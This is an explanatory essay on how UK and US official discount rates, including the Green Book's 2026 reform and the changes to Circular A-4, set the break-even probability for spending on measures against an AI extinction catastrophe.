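# Official government discount rates and the break-even probability for preventing AI catastrophe

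## What an official discount rate is and how it sets a break-even probability

Government economists commonly evaluate a flood wall, a vaccination program or a safety rule with cost-benefit analysis, in which they add up the costs and the benefits in money and compare the two sums. The costs and benefits seldom fall in the same years. A flood wall, for example, costs money now and prevents damage for a century. To make them comparable, governments prescribe a social discount rate, the percentage, net of inflation, by which analysts must reduce future costs and benefits for each year of delay. In the United Kingdom, the finance ministry, HM Treasury, sets the rate in the Green Book, its manual for judging public spending. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews federal regulations, sets it and issues its instructions as Circular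 A-4.

The discount rate hardly matters for a project that pays off within a year or two, but it matters a great deal for harm that is far off or permanent, such as extinction. Some AI researchers think that future AI systems could escape human control and kill everyone. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Estimates of that risk differ enormously, and no discount rate can show which is right. But a discount rate, a money value for human life and the price of a protective measure together determine the break-even probability, which is the smallest cut in the probability of catastrophe that would make the measure worth its cost.

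### Marking down the future

The present value of a future benefit is what it is worth today, after the markdown. There is a small example in HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026). A proposal yields £1,000 of benefit every year, in constant prices. At the British rate of 3.5%, the £1,000 that arrives next year is worth 1,000 ÷ 1.035 = £966 today, and the £1,000 that arrives in year 5 is worth only £842. The multiplier for year 5, 0.842, is that year's discount factor: the present worth of one unit of benefit received in a given future year. At a constant rate r, the factor for year t is

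discount factor = 1 / (1 + r)^t

The discount compounds each year, so at 3.5% the discount factor is 0.356 after thirty years. If the rate stayed at 3.5% for a century, the factor would be 0.032, and £1,000 of benefit a hundred years away would count for £32 now.

Why 3.5%, or any other figure? Many governments build their rate from a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule, after Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician who worked out in 1928 how much a nation ought to save. In the notation of HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) it reads

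r = ρ + μg

The symbol ρ covers reasons to prefer a benefit now even if people never grow richer. Most discussions include only pure time preference in ρ, which discounts future welfare just because it comes later. HM Treasury sets pure time preference at 0.5% and adds 1% for L, a term that officially allows for catastrophic and systemic risk, so ρ is 1.5%. The product μg is the wealth effect, where g is the expected yearly growth of consumption per person, 2%, and μ measures how fast the value of an extra pound falls as people get richer. With μ equal to 1, someone who consumes twice as much gets half as much good from an extra pound. At 2% growth, consumption doubles in about 35 years, so a pound delivered then does about half as much good as a pound delivered today. The wealth effect therefore adds 1 × 2% = 2% a year to the 1.5%, for a total discount rate of 3.5%.

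The £1,000 in year 5 can be broken down the same way. Discounting it for five years of time preference at 1.5% gives £928, and discounting that for five years of growth at 2% gives £841. This is £1 less than the official figure because the official rate is the sum of the two percentages, which approximates applying them one after the other.

Each of these inputs is open to dispute. HM Treasury cites plausible values for pure time preference from 0% to 1%, estimates of μ from 1.0 to 1.5, and growth figures between 1.7% and 2.2%. If L stays at 1%, the lowest values together give a rate of 2.7% and the highest give 5.3%. HM Treasury also uses a different μ, 1.3, when it gives extra weight to gains for poorer households, even though that calculation relies on the same principle that extra money is worth less to richer people. Using 1.3 in the Ramsey rule would raise the discount rate from 3.5%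 to 4.1%. An official rate is better thought of as a convention within a defensible range than as a measurement.

Some governments also lower the rate for distant years. A declining schedule is a set of official rates that fall in steps, each rate applying only to the years in its own band. Suppose the schedule is 3% for the first thirty years and 2% after that. The factor for year 100 is then thirty years of markdown at 3% followed by seventy at 2%, which comes to 0.103. A constant 3% would give 0.052. (Applying 2% to all hundred years, an easy mistake, gives 0.138.)

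HM Treasury lowers the discount rate for later years because the future values of its inputs are uncertain. If the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, the two discount factors should be averaged, because benefits are multiplied by the factor. The result is equivalent to a certain rate below the 3% average of the two rates. For year 10, the factors are 0.905 and 0.614, and their average of 0.760 corresponds to a certain rate of 2.8%. For year 100, they are 0.370 and 0.008, and their average of 0.189 corresponds to a certain rate of only 1.7%. The high-rate case contributes less to the average in later years, until nearly all of it comes from the low-rate case.

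### Time preference or the return on capital

The social rate of time preference, the rate at which people will trade consumption now for consumption later, can be estimated with the Ramsey rule or from market interest rates. OMB used market rates in its 2023 revision of Circular A-4, which stayed in force until 2025. OMB (2023) explains that households can lend to the US government at almost no risk, so the yield on long-term government debt, after inflation, is the rate at which they can move consumption into the future. OMB averaged thirty years of those yields and got 1.7%, then raised the figure to 2.0% to account better for inflation.

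A discount rate based on the return on capital reflects what the money would otherwise have earned. Suppose a regulation makes firms spend $1 billion that they would have invested in new factories yielding 7% a year. Society gives up that 7% return, so on this view the regulation should have to yield more. Several organizations and economists made a version of this argument to OMB in 2023. OMB replied that part of the return on capital compensates investors for bearing risk, and that this part doesn't belong in a rate applied to costs and benefits already adjusted for risk. It added that observed returns are inflated by market power and by damage that firms don't pay for, and that some of a regulation's cost reduces consumption rather than investment.

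For a catastrophe that ends human life, the point about displacement seems to matter most. The argument from capital concerns the cost of a protective measure. If the measure crowds out investment, the natural correction is to count its cost as higher, say $1.20 for every dollar spent, which would raise the break-even probability by 20%. Discounting the lives at 7%, instead of the 3% that time preference would suggest, raises it by 133%, whether or not the measure displaces any investment.

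The choice of discount rate involves an older dispute about whether a government should copy the preferences it observes. In 2023 OMB defended what economists call a descriptive approach, which bases policy on the tradeoffs people actually make. Critics answered that the impatience of people alive today is no reason to give less weight to the welfare of later generations. Observed behavior is also a weak guide to the right rate. Some commenters pointed to used-car buyers and to soldiers choosing between pay packages, whose choices imply rates as high as 20% or even 54%. OMB attributed these figures largely to bias and missing information. It conceded that government bond yields may also reflect some plain impatience, but saw no workable way to separate that from sensible reasons for preferring the present, such as the chance of not being alive later.

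### Running the analysis backwards

Cost-benefit analysis normally computes a net benefit from estimates of every input. When nobody can estimate one of the inputs, break-even analysis sets the net benefit to zero and solves for that input. In Circular A-4, OMB has long told agencies to use this method, also called threshold analysis, when a rule has important effects that they cannot value in money. The agency works out how small the unvalued benefit could be before the rule's costs exceeded its total benefits.

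The British term is switching value, which HM Treasury defines as the value a key variable would have to take for an option to stop being value for money. Analysts must compute switching values for the option they recommend. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) describes an imaginary project called Willow, which has benefits with a present value of £3,540,000, running costs with a present value of £958,000 and an initial investment of £2,000,000. The net benefit would be zero if the investment were 3,540,000 − 958,000 = £2,582,000. The investment budget could therefore overrun by 29% before Willow's costs exceeded its benefits. An official who knows how often such budgets overrun can judge whether that margin is enough.

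The same method works for benefits that have no price. HM Treasury counts national security among the things that analysts generally cannot express in money. It suggests that they calculate how much such a benefit would have to be worth for the proposal to break even, then use past evidence to argue whether a value that large is likely.

For a catastrophe, what analysts lack is usually a probability. According to the Green Book, the simplest way to show uncertainty is a central estimate with a range around it. Analysts may use an expected value as the central estimate, which is the sum of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. HM Treasury acknowledges that these probabilities are often subjective and hard to estimate, and that the usual statistical ranges often miss tail risks, which are rare outcomes with extreme costs, such as a pandemic. Solving for the break-even probability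 does not remove this difficulty, but it leaves analysts with a somewhat easier question. They have to judge whether a measure would change the probability of catastrophe by at least a definite amount, rather than estimate how likely the catastrophe is and exactly how much the measure would change that.

### The formula

Suppose a measure costs C today and lowers by Δp the probability of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in a country. The country has a constant population of N people, with a newborn replacing each person who dies. V is the value of a life-year, the money value officials place on one additional year of life.

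If the catastrophe struck now, the country would lose N life-years next year, N the year after, and so on without end. The loss in year t has a present value of N × V × 1/(1 + r)^t. To add up all the years, N and V can stand outside the sum, which leaves the discount factors alone:

D = 1/(1 + r) + 1/(1 + r)² + 1/(1 + r)³ + …

D is the number of discounted life-years, the sum of the discount factors over all future years counted. It expresses how many present life-years one person's place in the population is worth. If the rate r is constant and the sum is infinite, D = 1/r, because multiplying the sum by (1 + r) gives 1 plus the original sum, so (1 + r)D = 1 + D. For example, a bank deposit of $33.33 at 3% interest pays $1 a year forever, so that stream of payments is worth $33.33.

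The catastrophe would thus destroy N × V × D, and the expected benefit of the measure is Δp times that. Setting the benefit equal to the cost gives

break-even probability = cost / (population × value of a life-year × discounted life-years)

Under a declining schedule, D no longer equals 1/r, and the analyst adds up the discounted life-years from each rate period. With a rate of 3% for thirty years and 2% afterwards, the first thirty years contribute 19.6 discounted life-years and all later years contribute 20.6. The total of 40.2 lies between the 33.3 from a constant 3% and the 50 from a constant 2%.

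Official appraisals usually stop counting at some year. HM Treasury prescribes 60 years for infrastructure and 10 years for regulations, though it asks departments to agree a longer period with it for things like vaccination programs and nuclear waste storage. The cut-off can matter more than the rate. At 3%, one life-year per year adds up to 33.3 discounted life-years with no cut-off, 27.7 over 60 years, and only 8.5 over 10 years.

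### The benchmark case

Official rates can be compared by applying each one to the same example, a country with a constant population of 340 million, about that of the United States. A life-year is valued at $500,000, and the measure costs $100 billion, all due today. These figures are illustrative, and no government has adopted this combination.

Each year of the country's continued existence is then worth 340 million × $500,000 = $170 trillion. At a discount rate of 3%, all future years add up to 33.3 discounted years, so the catastrophe would cost about $5.7 quadrillion. Dividing $100 billion by that gives a break-even probability of 0.0018%, or 1 in 57,000. The probability is 0.0041% (1 in 24,000) at 7% and 0.0012% (1 in 85,000) at 2%.

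The figure of 1 in 57,000 is the amount by which the measure has to reduce the probability of catastrophe, not the level of risk above which it is worthwhile. If the probability of catastrophe is 1%, a $100 billion measure breaks even at a 3% discount rate when it removes about 0.18% of the danger, which lowers the probability from 1% to 0.9982%. If the probability is 0.1%, the measure has to remove about 1.8% of the danger. If the probability is below 1 in 57,000, even a measure that eliminated the danger would not be worth the money. A measure that does nothing fails at any level of danger and any discount rate, so an argument that AI is very dangerous does not by itself justify a particular program.

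The break-even probability is proportional to the program's cost. Compared with a $100 billion program, a $1 billion program needs a cut in risk a hundred times smaller, 1 in 5.7 million, and a $1 trillion program needs one ten times larger. Spreading the $100 billion over ten equal annual payments, starting a year from now, reduces its present value at a 3% discount rate to $85 billion and lowers the threshold by 15%. Counting all 8.2 billion people in the world at the same $500,000 each would divide the threshold by about 24.

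The figure of $170 trillion a year deserves suspicion because it is more than five times the annual output of the US economy, and nobody could pay it. It comes from scaling up the value of a statistical life, the money value officials place on preventing one expected death, which they derive from what people pay for small cuts in risk. Forty years of life at $500,000 a year come to $11.6 million at a 3% discount rate, close to the values above $10 million that US agencies have used in recent years. Extinction is the extreme case of what economists call a non-marginal change, one large enough to alter the path of the whole economy or population, so valuation methods based on small changes cannot price it directly.

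However, the benchmark depends less on the total than it may seem to. Spread over 340 million people, $100 billion is $294 each, and it buys each person a reduction of 1 in some tens of thousands in the chance of being killed. Officials derive the value of a statistical life from just this kind of trade. The multiplication is much harder to justify for later generations, because nobody can ask them what they would pay.

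### People alive now, and a catastrophe twenty years away

The discount rate determines how much of the benchmark total belongs to those later generations. Suppose everyone alive today lives 40 more years and is then replaced by someone not yet born. People alive today then account for 1 − 1/(1 + r)^40 of the discounted life-years, which is 93% at a rate of 7%, 69% at 3% and 55% at 2%.

Assuming that everyone has exactly 40 years left to live is crude, since a population includes babies and ninety-year-olds. If remaining lifetimes are instead spread evenly between zero and 80 years, which gives the same average, the shares drop to 82%, 62% and 50%. Under either assumption, people alive now account for at least half of the value at the rates governments use. At a 3% rate, with 40 years each, excluding people not yet born raises the break-even probability only from 1 in 57,000 to 1 in 39,000.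 The case for spending on extinction risk at official rates therefore does not depend on any view about what people today owe to the unborn.

The calculation so far treats the catastrophe as immediate. If it would instead happen in 20 years but the measure is paid for today, every lost life-year moves 20 years further into the future. The whole benefit is then multiplied by the discount factor for year 20, which is 0.26 at 7%, 0.55 at 3% and 0.67 at 2%.

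| Discount rate | Discounted life-years | Break-even, catastrophe now | Share of people alive now (40 years each) | Factor for a 20-year delay | Break-even, catastrophe in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 14.3 | 0.0041% (1 in 24,000) | 93% | 0.26 | 0.016% (1 in 6,300) |
| 3% | 33.3 | 0.0018% (1 in 57,000) | 69% | 0.55 | 0.0032% (1 in 31,000) |
| 2% | 50 | 0.0012% (1 in 85,000) | 55% | 0.67 | 0.0017% (1 in 57,000) |

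The choice of rate matters more when the catastrophe is further away. The thresholds at 7% and 2% differ by a factor of 3.5 for an immediate catastrophe and by a factor of 9 for one 20 years away. A 20-year delay also reduces the share of the loss borne by people alive now, because they would have only 20 of their 40 years left to lose. Their share falls to 74% at 7%, 45% at 3% and 33% at 2%. The assumed date of the catastrophe matters about as much in this calculation as the dispute over rates, because a catastrophe in 20 years at 2% has nearly the same threshold as an immediate one at 3%.

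All of these figures hold the value of a life-year constant at $500,000. People tend to pay more for safety as they grow richer, so the value of a life-year may rise over time, which would counteract the discounting.

Without discounting, the endless sum has no finite value, so the analyst has to assume how long humanity would otherwise last. If that is a million years, roughly the span of a typical mammal species, one place in the population is worth a million life-years. This is 30,000 times the figure at 3%, and it lowers the break-even probability for the $100 billion measure to about 1 in 1.7 billion. People alive now account for 0.004% of the total. At 3%, everything after year 150 contributes about 1% of the value, so it makes almost no difference whether humanity would have lasted another thousand years or another million.

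## United States: Circular A-4 in 2003, in 2023 and since its reversal in 2025

OMB tells US agencies to use two of the three rates in the benchmark table, 3% and 7%. It adopted both in 2003 and replaced them in November 2023 with a single rate of 2% that declines slowly after 2079. In 2025 it went back to 3% and 7% on President Trump's orders.

Circular A-4 governs the analyses that federal agencies write for their most important regulations, broadly those that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the branch of OMB that reviews regulations, checks each agency's estimate of a rule's costs and benefits against the Circular. A companion document, Circular A-94, covers federal spending. A rule that forced AI companies to spend $100 billion on safety would therefore fall under A-4, and a $100 billion government research program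 under A-94. Neither document binds Congress.

### The 3% and 7% rates

In the 2003 Circular, OMB told agencies to calculate a rule's net benefits at discount rates of both 3% and 7%. The 3% rate is an estimate of the social rate of time preference. OMB took the yield on ten-year Treasury notes, subtracted consumer price inflation, averaged the result over the thirty years up to 2002 and got 3.1%, which it rounded.

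The 7% rate is an estimate of what private capital earns before tax, and OMB meant it for rules that displace private investment. The report in which OMB (2003) printed the Circular also has an appendix on pre-tax returns to private capital from 1947 to 2001.

Even in 2003, OMB regarded 7% as an approximation. It preferred the markup on costs described in the previous section. The analyst multiplies any displaced investment by a shadow price of capital, which is the present value of the consumption that one dollar of investment eventually produces, and then discounts everything at the rate of time preference.

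A high discount rate is a poor substitute for that correction when the benefits are far away. Discounting a benefit at 7% instead of 3% is equivalent to keeping 3% and marking up the cost. For a benefit that arrives five years after the cost, the markup is 21%, about the same as a shadow price of 1.2. For a benefit fifty years away, the 7% rate multiplies the cost by 6.7, and for one a hundred years away by 45, although the rule displaces the same amount of investment each time.

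### From 3% to 2.0%

In 2023 OMB kept its 2003 method for estimating time preference and mostly updated the data. For 2003 to 2022 it used the yields on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), government bonds whose principal rises with consumer prices, so their yields are already net of inflation. For 1993 to 2002, before its TIPS data begin, it subtracted inflation from the yields on ordinary ten-year notes, as it had in 2003. The thirty-year average was 1.7%. Using ordinary notes for all thirty years would have given 1.4%.

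The other 0.3 points come from a change of price index. TIPS are indexed to the consumer price index, which several commenters said overstates inflation, partly because it doesn't fully account for people switching to cheaper goods when prices change. OMB agreed that the price index for personal consumption expenditures was better. That index rises about 0.3 points a year more slowly, so using it raised the real rate from 1.7% to 2.0%.

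The length of the averaging period matters more than the index. OMB reported that averaging over 35 years would have given 2.0%, and over 40 years 2.6%, both before the 0.3-point adjustment, because the longer periods include the high real interest rates of the 1980s. With the adjustment, the 40-year average is 2.9%, almost the old rate, and the break-even probability in the benchmark would be 1 in 59,000 instead of 1 in 85,000. The average falls again over longer periods, to 2.2% before adjustment for the 55 years to 2022. OMB also cited a study of relatively safe assets around the world that found an average real return of about 0.8% from 1900 to 2016, which would make the break-even probability about 1 in 210,000. OMB defended thirty years as long enough to smooth out recessions and short enough to pick up lasting changes in interest rates.

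Some peer reviewers, including Christina Romer, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, suspected that recessions and the Federal Reserve's response to them had made recent yields unusually low. OMB answered that real rates had been falling for about forty years, starting some twenty years before the 2007 recession. It added that when the Federal Reserve's rate was stuck near zero, real rates were if anything higher than the Federal Reserve would have chosen. The argument about timing seems hard to rebut, though it does not show that rates will stay low.

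OMB conceded that other factors probably made its 2.0% rate too high. Investors pay tax on bond interest, the government could conceivably default, and buyers want some extra yield for tying up money for ten years. TIPS are also harder to sell than ordinary Treasury bonds, which has added about 0.3 percentage points to their yield. OMB did not correct for these factors because, it said, the adjustments could introduce errors of their own.

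### Dropping 7%

OMB objected in 2023 that the return on capital includes a reward for risk and profits from market power. It also noted that the 2003 text omitted the possibility that a regulation could increase investment as well as displace it. A rule that increases investment would call for a discount rate below 3%.

OMB therefore dropped the 7% rate and told agencies to use the shadow price of capital directly. For a rule likely to have large effects on investment, the agency was to discount at 2% and test two extreme cases, one with all the costs falling on capital and one with all the benefits doing so, multiplying the affected side by 1.2. The shadow price is 1.2 if no foreign money enters the country and 1.0 if foreign investors can freely replace whatever investment the rule displaces. OMB thought 1.0 was closer to the truth for the United States.

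Most of the published estimates of the shadow price of capital that OMB relied on lay between 1.1 and 1.3. Some commenters argued for a much higher figure. They said the estimates should use the share that people save of each additional dollar, which they put at 80%, instead of the average savings rate of about 20%. OMB replied that an 80% rate makes the shadow price infinite in the standard models. It also cited evidence from the housing collapse of 2006 to 2009, which implies that people save 20% to 40% of a change in their housing wealth.

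### A hundred thousand interest-rate paths

Market prices give little information about interest rates a century ahead, so OMB built its long-term schedule by simulation, adapting a model by the economists Michael Bauer and Glenn Rudebusch. The simulation generates 100,000 possible interest-rate paths. In each, the rate stays at 2% for thirty years and is then the sum of a slow trend and a short-lived cycle.

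The trend is a random walk. It changes each year by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points and has no tendency to return to its starting level. The cycle has larger shocks, with a standard deviation of about 0.95 points, but they fade quickly because only 70% of any deviation carries over to the next year. OMB does not let the rate fall below zero.

The small steps in the trend add up to a standard deviation of 2 points after a hundred years. That is as large as the starting rate, so many paths are at or near zero while others have reached 4% or more. OMB turns each path into discount factors, averages the 100,000 factors for each year, and calculates the discount rate from the fall in the average between one year and the next. Paths with high rates contribute less and less to the average, as in the earlier example with rates of 1% and 5%, so the resulting rate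 declines.

OMB (2023) published the schedule in an appendix that covers 150 years, and offered agencies rates for later years on request. The table gives the official rate for each period and the number of discounted life-years the period contributes, counting from 2026. The last column shows what the same years would contribute at a constant 2%.

| Years | Official rate | Discounted life-years, 2023 schedule | Discounted life-years, constant 2% |
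|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2079 | 2.0% | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| 2080–2094 | 1.9% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2095–2105 | 1.8% | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 2106–2115 | 1.7% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 2116–2125 | 1.6% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 2126–2134 | 1.5% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 2135–2143 | 1.4% | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 2144–2153 | 1.3% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 2154–2163 | 1.2% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 2164–2172 | 1.1% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Total to 2172 | | 48.7 | 47.2 |
| After 2172 | 1.1% (assumed) | 7.8 | 2.8 |
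| Total | | 56.4 | 50.0 |

How fast the rates decline depends on modeling choices. To be conservative, OMB chose a small variance for the trend, and a larger one would have made the rates fall faster. OMB also acknowledged that the floor at zero strongly influences the results. The schedule would have fallen more steeply if OMB had allowed negative rates in some years and ruled out only a negative total.

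A group of commenters worried that a declining schedule of discount rates could lead the government to approve a project now and reject it later with no change in the facts. OMB cited a 2014 paper by Kenneth Arrow and other economists, who argued that this happens only if the government never revises the schedule. If it updates the rates as it learns more, a changed decision reflects new information. OMB therefore planned to update the schedule every three years.

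### The benchmark under each version

All the rows below use the benchmark case from the previous section.

| Version of Circular A-4 | Discounted life-years | Break-even, catastrophe now | Break-even, catastrophe in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 text at 7% | 14.3 | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 6,300 |
| 2003 text at 3% | 33.3 | 1 in 57,000 | 1 in 31,000 |
| 2023 schedule, counting to 2172 | 48.7 | 1 in 83,000 | 1 in 55,000 |
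| 2023 schedule, 1.1% for ever after 2172 | 56.4 | 1 in 96,000 | 1 in 68,000 |
| Constant 2%, for comparison | 50.0 | 1 in 85,000 | 1 in 57,000 |

Lowering the discount rate from 7% to a constant 2% adds 35.7 discounted life-years. The decline in the rate after 2079 adds only another 6.4, and about three-quarters of that comes from the years after 2172, for which OMB published no rates. By 2080 a life-year counts for about a third of a present one, so a slightly lower rate from then on adds little. The decline raises the value of preventing a catastrophe by 13% if it is immediate and by 19% if it is 20 years away.

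The published rates were still falling by 0.1 percentage points every nine or ten years when the table ended, so a permanent rate of 1.1% is probably too high. With a rate of 0.5% after 2172, the total would be 65.7 discounted life-years and the threshold 1 in 112,000. If the rate fell to zero and stayed there, the sum would be infinite, and the threshold would again depend on how long humanity is expected to last.

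The shadow price has little effect on the threshold. If all of the $100 billion came out of investment and the shadow price were 1.2, the 2023 threshold would rise from 1 in 83,000 to 1 in 69,000. The 7% rate, which OMB introduced to account for displaced investment, gives a threshold of 1 in 24,000.

### One rate or several

Economists who favored a single rate wanted to account for time and risk separately. The yield on a safe bond compensates investors only for waiting. They wanted analysts to convert an uncertain benefit to its certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that people would value as much as the gamble, and then discount that amount at the safe rate. OMB had recommended this procedure since 1996. A group of 102 economists endorsed OMB's draft of April 2023, in which the rate was still 1.7%, citing the long decline in real interest rates. The econometrician James Stock defended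 the draft's thirty-year average of bond yields as a reasonable balance and supported the simulated schedule. Another commenter argued for a single rate on the grounds that the two rates in the 2003 text had led to incorrect analyses and "myths" about how to use them.

At least five peer reviewers disagreed and asked OMB to let agencies show their results at several rates. OMB answered that the shadow-price tests in effect already did this, since raising the cost is equivalent to raising the discount rate on later benefits. It also told agencies to publish undiscounted costs and benefits for each year, so anyone could apply a different rate.

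The largest disagreement was about risk. If a project pays off mainly when the economy is doing well, its benefits are worth less to people than a safe bond with the same average payoff, and many economists would discount them at a higher rate. How much higher depends on the project's beta, a measure of how closely its payoff follows the economy. William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, recommended 1% for a safe project and 7% to 8% for one as risky as the economy as a whole. Joshua Rauh, a finance professor at Stanford, proposed 3%, 8.5% and 14% for different levels of risk. Romer guessed, "very tentatively," that the addition should be 0.5 to 2 percentage points.

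In the benchmark, the break-even probability is 1 in 170,000 at Nordhaus's 1% rate and 1 in 24,000 at his 7% rate. The assumed riskiness of the benefits of survival can therefore change the break-even probability by a factor of about seven, roughly twice the factor between the 2003 text at 7% and the 2023 schedule.

OMB decided against a general addition because nobody had a good estimate of the average beta for regulations, or even knew whether it was positive. Many regulations help most when things go badly, as insurance does, and for those the discount rate should be lower. OMB did allow an addition for government investments in its 2023 revision of Circular A-94, since some, such as new bridges, are used most when the economy is booming. It put the average adjustment at 1.1 percentage points, which raises the rate from 2.0% to 3.1%. At 3.1%, the benchmark threshold is 1 in 55,000.

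A measure against an AI catastrophe looks more like insurance than like a bridge, because its benefits come when the alternative is the worst possible outcome. This supports a lower discount rate. But an AI catastrophe may also be most likely in a future where AI has made the economy grow unusually fast, which supports a higher one. OMB's refusal to guess the sign of the risk adjustment therefore seems reasonable, though it leaves a large uncertainty out of the 2% rate.

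Other critics wanted a lower rate for the distant future. Cameron Hepburn, Nicholas Stern and Joseph Stiglitz supported the draft's 1.7% for the near term but suggested long-term rates of around 0.5%. If 2% applied for thirty years and 0.5% thereafter, the benchmark would have 133 discounted life-years and a threshold of 1 in 226,000. A declining schedule can therefore greatly lower the threshold if the rate falls early and far, but OMB's fell late and gradually.

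In its comment to OMB, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2023), a free-market think tank, rejected the premise that a rate taken from markets could be neutral. It doubted that a society has a time preference at all, since a society consists of people with different values who live at different times. It asked OMB to drop the proposed 1.7% rate and to admit that any social discount rate is a normative policy choice. OMB kept its market-based approach.

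### The reversal

On January 31, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). Section 6(b) directs the OMB director to revoke the 2023 Circular A-4 and all its appendices and to reinstate the 2003 version. The 2023 version had applied to proposed rules since March 2024 but to most final rules for only a month.

The same order makes the break-even probability less decisive than it used to be. For every new regulation, an agency must identify at least ten existing ones to repeal, and it must offset the new costs by eliminating old ones. OMB's director also caps the total cost that agencies may add each year. A rule's benefits do not count toward these limits. According to *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, OIRA uses 7% to adjust costs and savings to a common year, so a continuing cost of $200 million counts as $187 million if it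 starts in 2025 and $163 million if it starts in 2027. A $100 billion AI safety rule could easily pass the benchmark test and still need enormous savings elsewhere, or an exemption. The order exempts regulations issued with respect to national security, and the director can exempt others.

Both sides have complained about peer review. The Regulatory Right-to-Know Act of 2000 requires OMB to obtain independent outside review of its guidelines for measuring costs and benefits. For the 2023 revision, an outside contractor chose nine reviewers, including W. Kip Viscusi, an economist known for his work on the value of a statistical life. OMB also received 4,498 public comments. In *Peer Review of the Proposed Update of OMB Circular A-4*, Viscusi (2023) writes that the only consequential change to the draft was raising the discount rate from 1.7% to 2%. Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular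 A-4* lists the new rate among the differences and notes that OMB kept its recommendations on distributional weighting, which counts a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer person.

A more serious complaint is that the 2025 order discarded a peer-reviewed text by presidential instruction. Experts have invoked the Act against the order, according to *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* by EDGI, a network of researchers who monitor federal environmental policy. A defender of the order could reply that the 2003 text also went through public comment and peer review. The order does not address whether bringing back an old text legally counts as issuing new guidelines. Support for some kind of revision has continued since the reversal. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026) drew on his own comments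 as a peer reviewer to argue that an update was justified, with some caveats.

OMB does not appear to have issued a newer Circular A-4 as of early October 2026. It reinstated an earlier Circular A-94 in April 2025, and in March 2026 it announced that year's discount rates for A-94, which are easy to mistake for new A-4 rates. *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (OMB, 2026) limits these rates to questions such as whether to lease or buy a building, and states that they do not apply to regulatory analysis. The 2023 schedule was due for its first update in 2026, but the order had already revoked it, so the 3% that agencies use today is still based on bond yields that end in 2002.

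## United Kingdom: the Green Book's declining schedule and its 2026 reform

Britain uses one manual to evaluate both public spending and regulation, so an AI safety law and an AI safety research program would be evaluated at the same discount rate. From 2003 until October 2026, that rate was 3.5% for the first thirty years and lower for later ones. The government has now cut the 3.5% to 3%, on the advice of two academic economists who also proposed new rates for distant years.

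### The schedule from 2003

Before 2003, HM Treasury based its discount rate on the return that money would have earned in the private sector. In 2003 it switched to social time preference and used the Ramsey rule to get 3.5%. The 2% growth rate in that calculation is the average growth in consumption per person between 1949 and 1999, so it was 27 years out of date by 2026.

In 2003, HM Treasury also began using lower rates for distant years, two decades before OMB did, and many other governments followed. The rate was 3.5% for years 1 to 30, 3.0% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that. Each rate applied only to the years in its own band, so £1,000 arriving in year 100 had a present value of £51, compared with £32 at a constant 3.5%.

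The original schedule went on falling, to 2.0% after year 125, 1.5% after year 200 and 1.0% after year 300. Since 2018 HM Treasury has told analysts to stop counting at year 125. Although this gives no weight to anyone living in the 23rd century, it reduces the total only from 31.3 discounted life-years to 29.8, because by year 125 a life-year counts for less than 3% of a present one.

### Rebuilding the risk-free rate

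During a wider review of the Green Book in 2025, several users complained about its approach to discounting. In December 2025 James Murray, then Chief Secretary to the Treasury, asked Mark Freeman of the University of York and Ben Groom of the University of Exeter to re-examine that approach. The two had reviewed the rate for HM Treasury in 2018 with the economist Michael Spackman. For the new review, Freeman and Groom surveyed users, consulted academics abroad and re-estimated the models behind the schedule.

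Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) recommended a standard rate of 3% for the first thirty years. This rate is the sum of a 2% risk-free rate, which is the right rate for discounting a benefit that is certain to arrive, and 1% for project risk. The report is independent and does not represent government policy.

| Input | Long-standing value | Recommended value | Range the reviewers find plausible |
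|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0% or 0.5% |
| μ, how fast extra money loses value | 1 | 1.25 | 1 to 1.5 |
| Growth in consumption per person | 2% | 1.5% | 1% to 1.75% |
| Rare disasters | none | −0.5% | −1% to 0% |
| Risk-free rate from these inputs | 2.5% | 1.875% | |
| Risk-free rate adopted | 2.5% | 2% | |
| Addition for risk (L) | 1% | 1% | |
| Standard rate, years 1 to 30 | 3.5% | 3% | |

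The lower growth figure is roughly in line with consumption growth over the last fifty years and with official long-term forecasts. On its own, it would cut the rate by half a point. But the reviewers also raised μ to 1.25, partly to end the awkward practice of using 1 for comparisons between generations and 1.3 for comparisons between rich and poor households. The higher μ adds back nearly 0.4 points. Those two changes alone would give a risk-free rate of 2.4% and leave the standard rate almost unchanged at 3.5%.

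Most of the cut therefore comes from the new term for rare disasters, which reflects precautionary saving. People who fear a deep slump value a guaranteed future pound more highly, because it might arrive when they badly need it. Suppose, for illustration, that each year carries a 1 in 130 chance that consumption falls by a third. With μ at 1.25, an extra pound would be worth 1.66 times as much in such a year. Averaged over good and bad years, that raises the expected value of a future pound by 0.66 ÷ 130, or about 0.5%, which lowers the discount rate by about half a percentage point.

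The severity and frequency of disasters are hard to estimate, and Freeman and Groom put the plausible size of the adjustment between zero and one percentage point. If every input were at its most extreme value, the risk-free rate could be as low as 0% or as high as 3.1%. Freeman and Groom warn against reading the Ramsey rule literally, and chose 2% after comparing the rule's result with their survey, other countries' guidance and bond yields.

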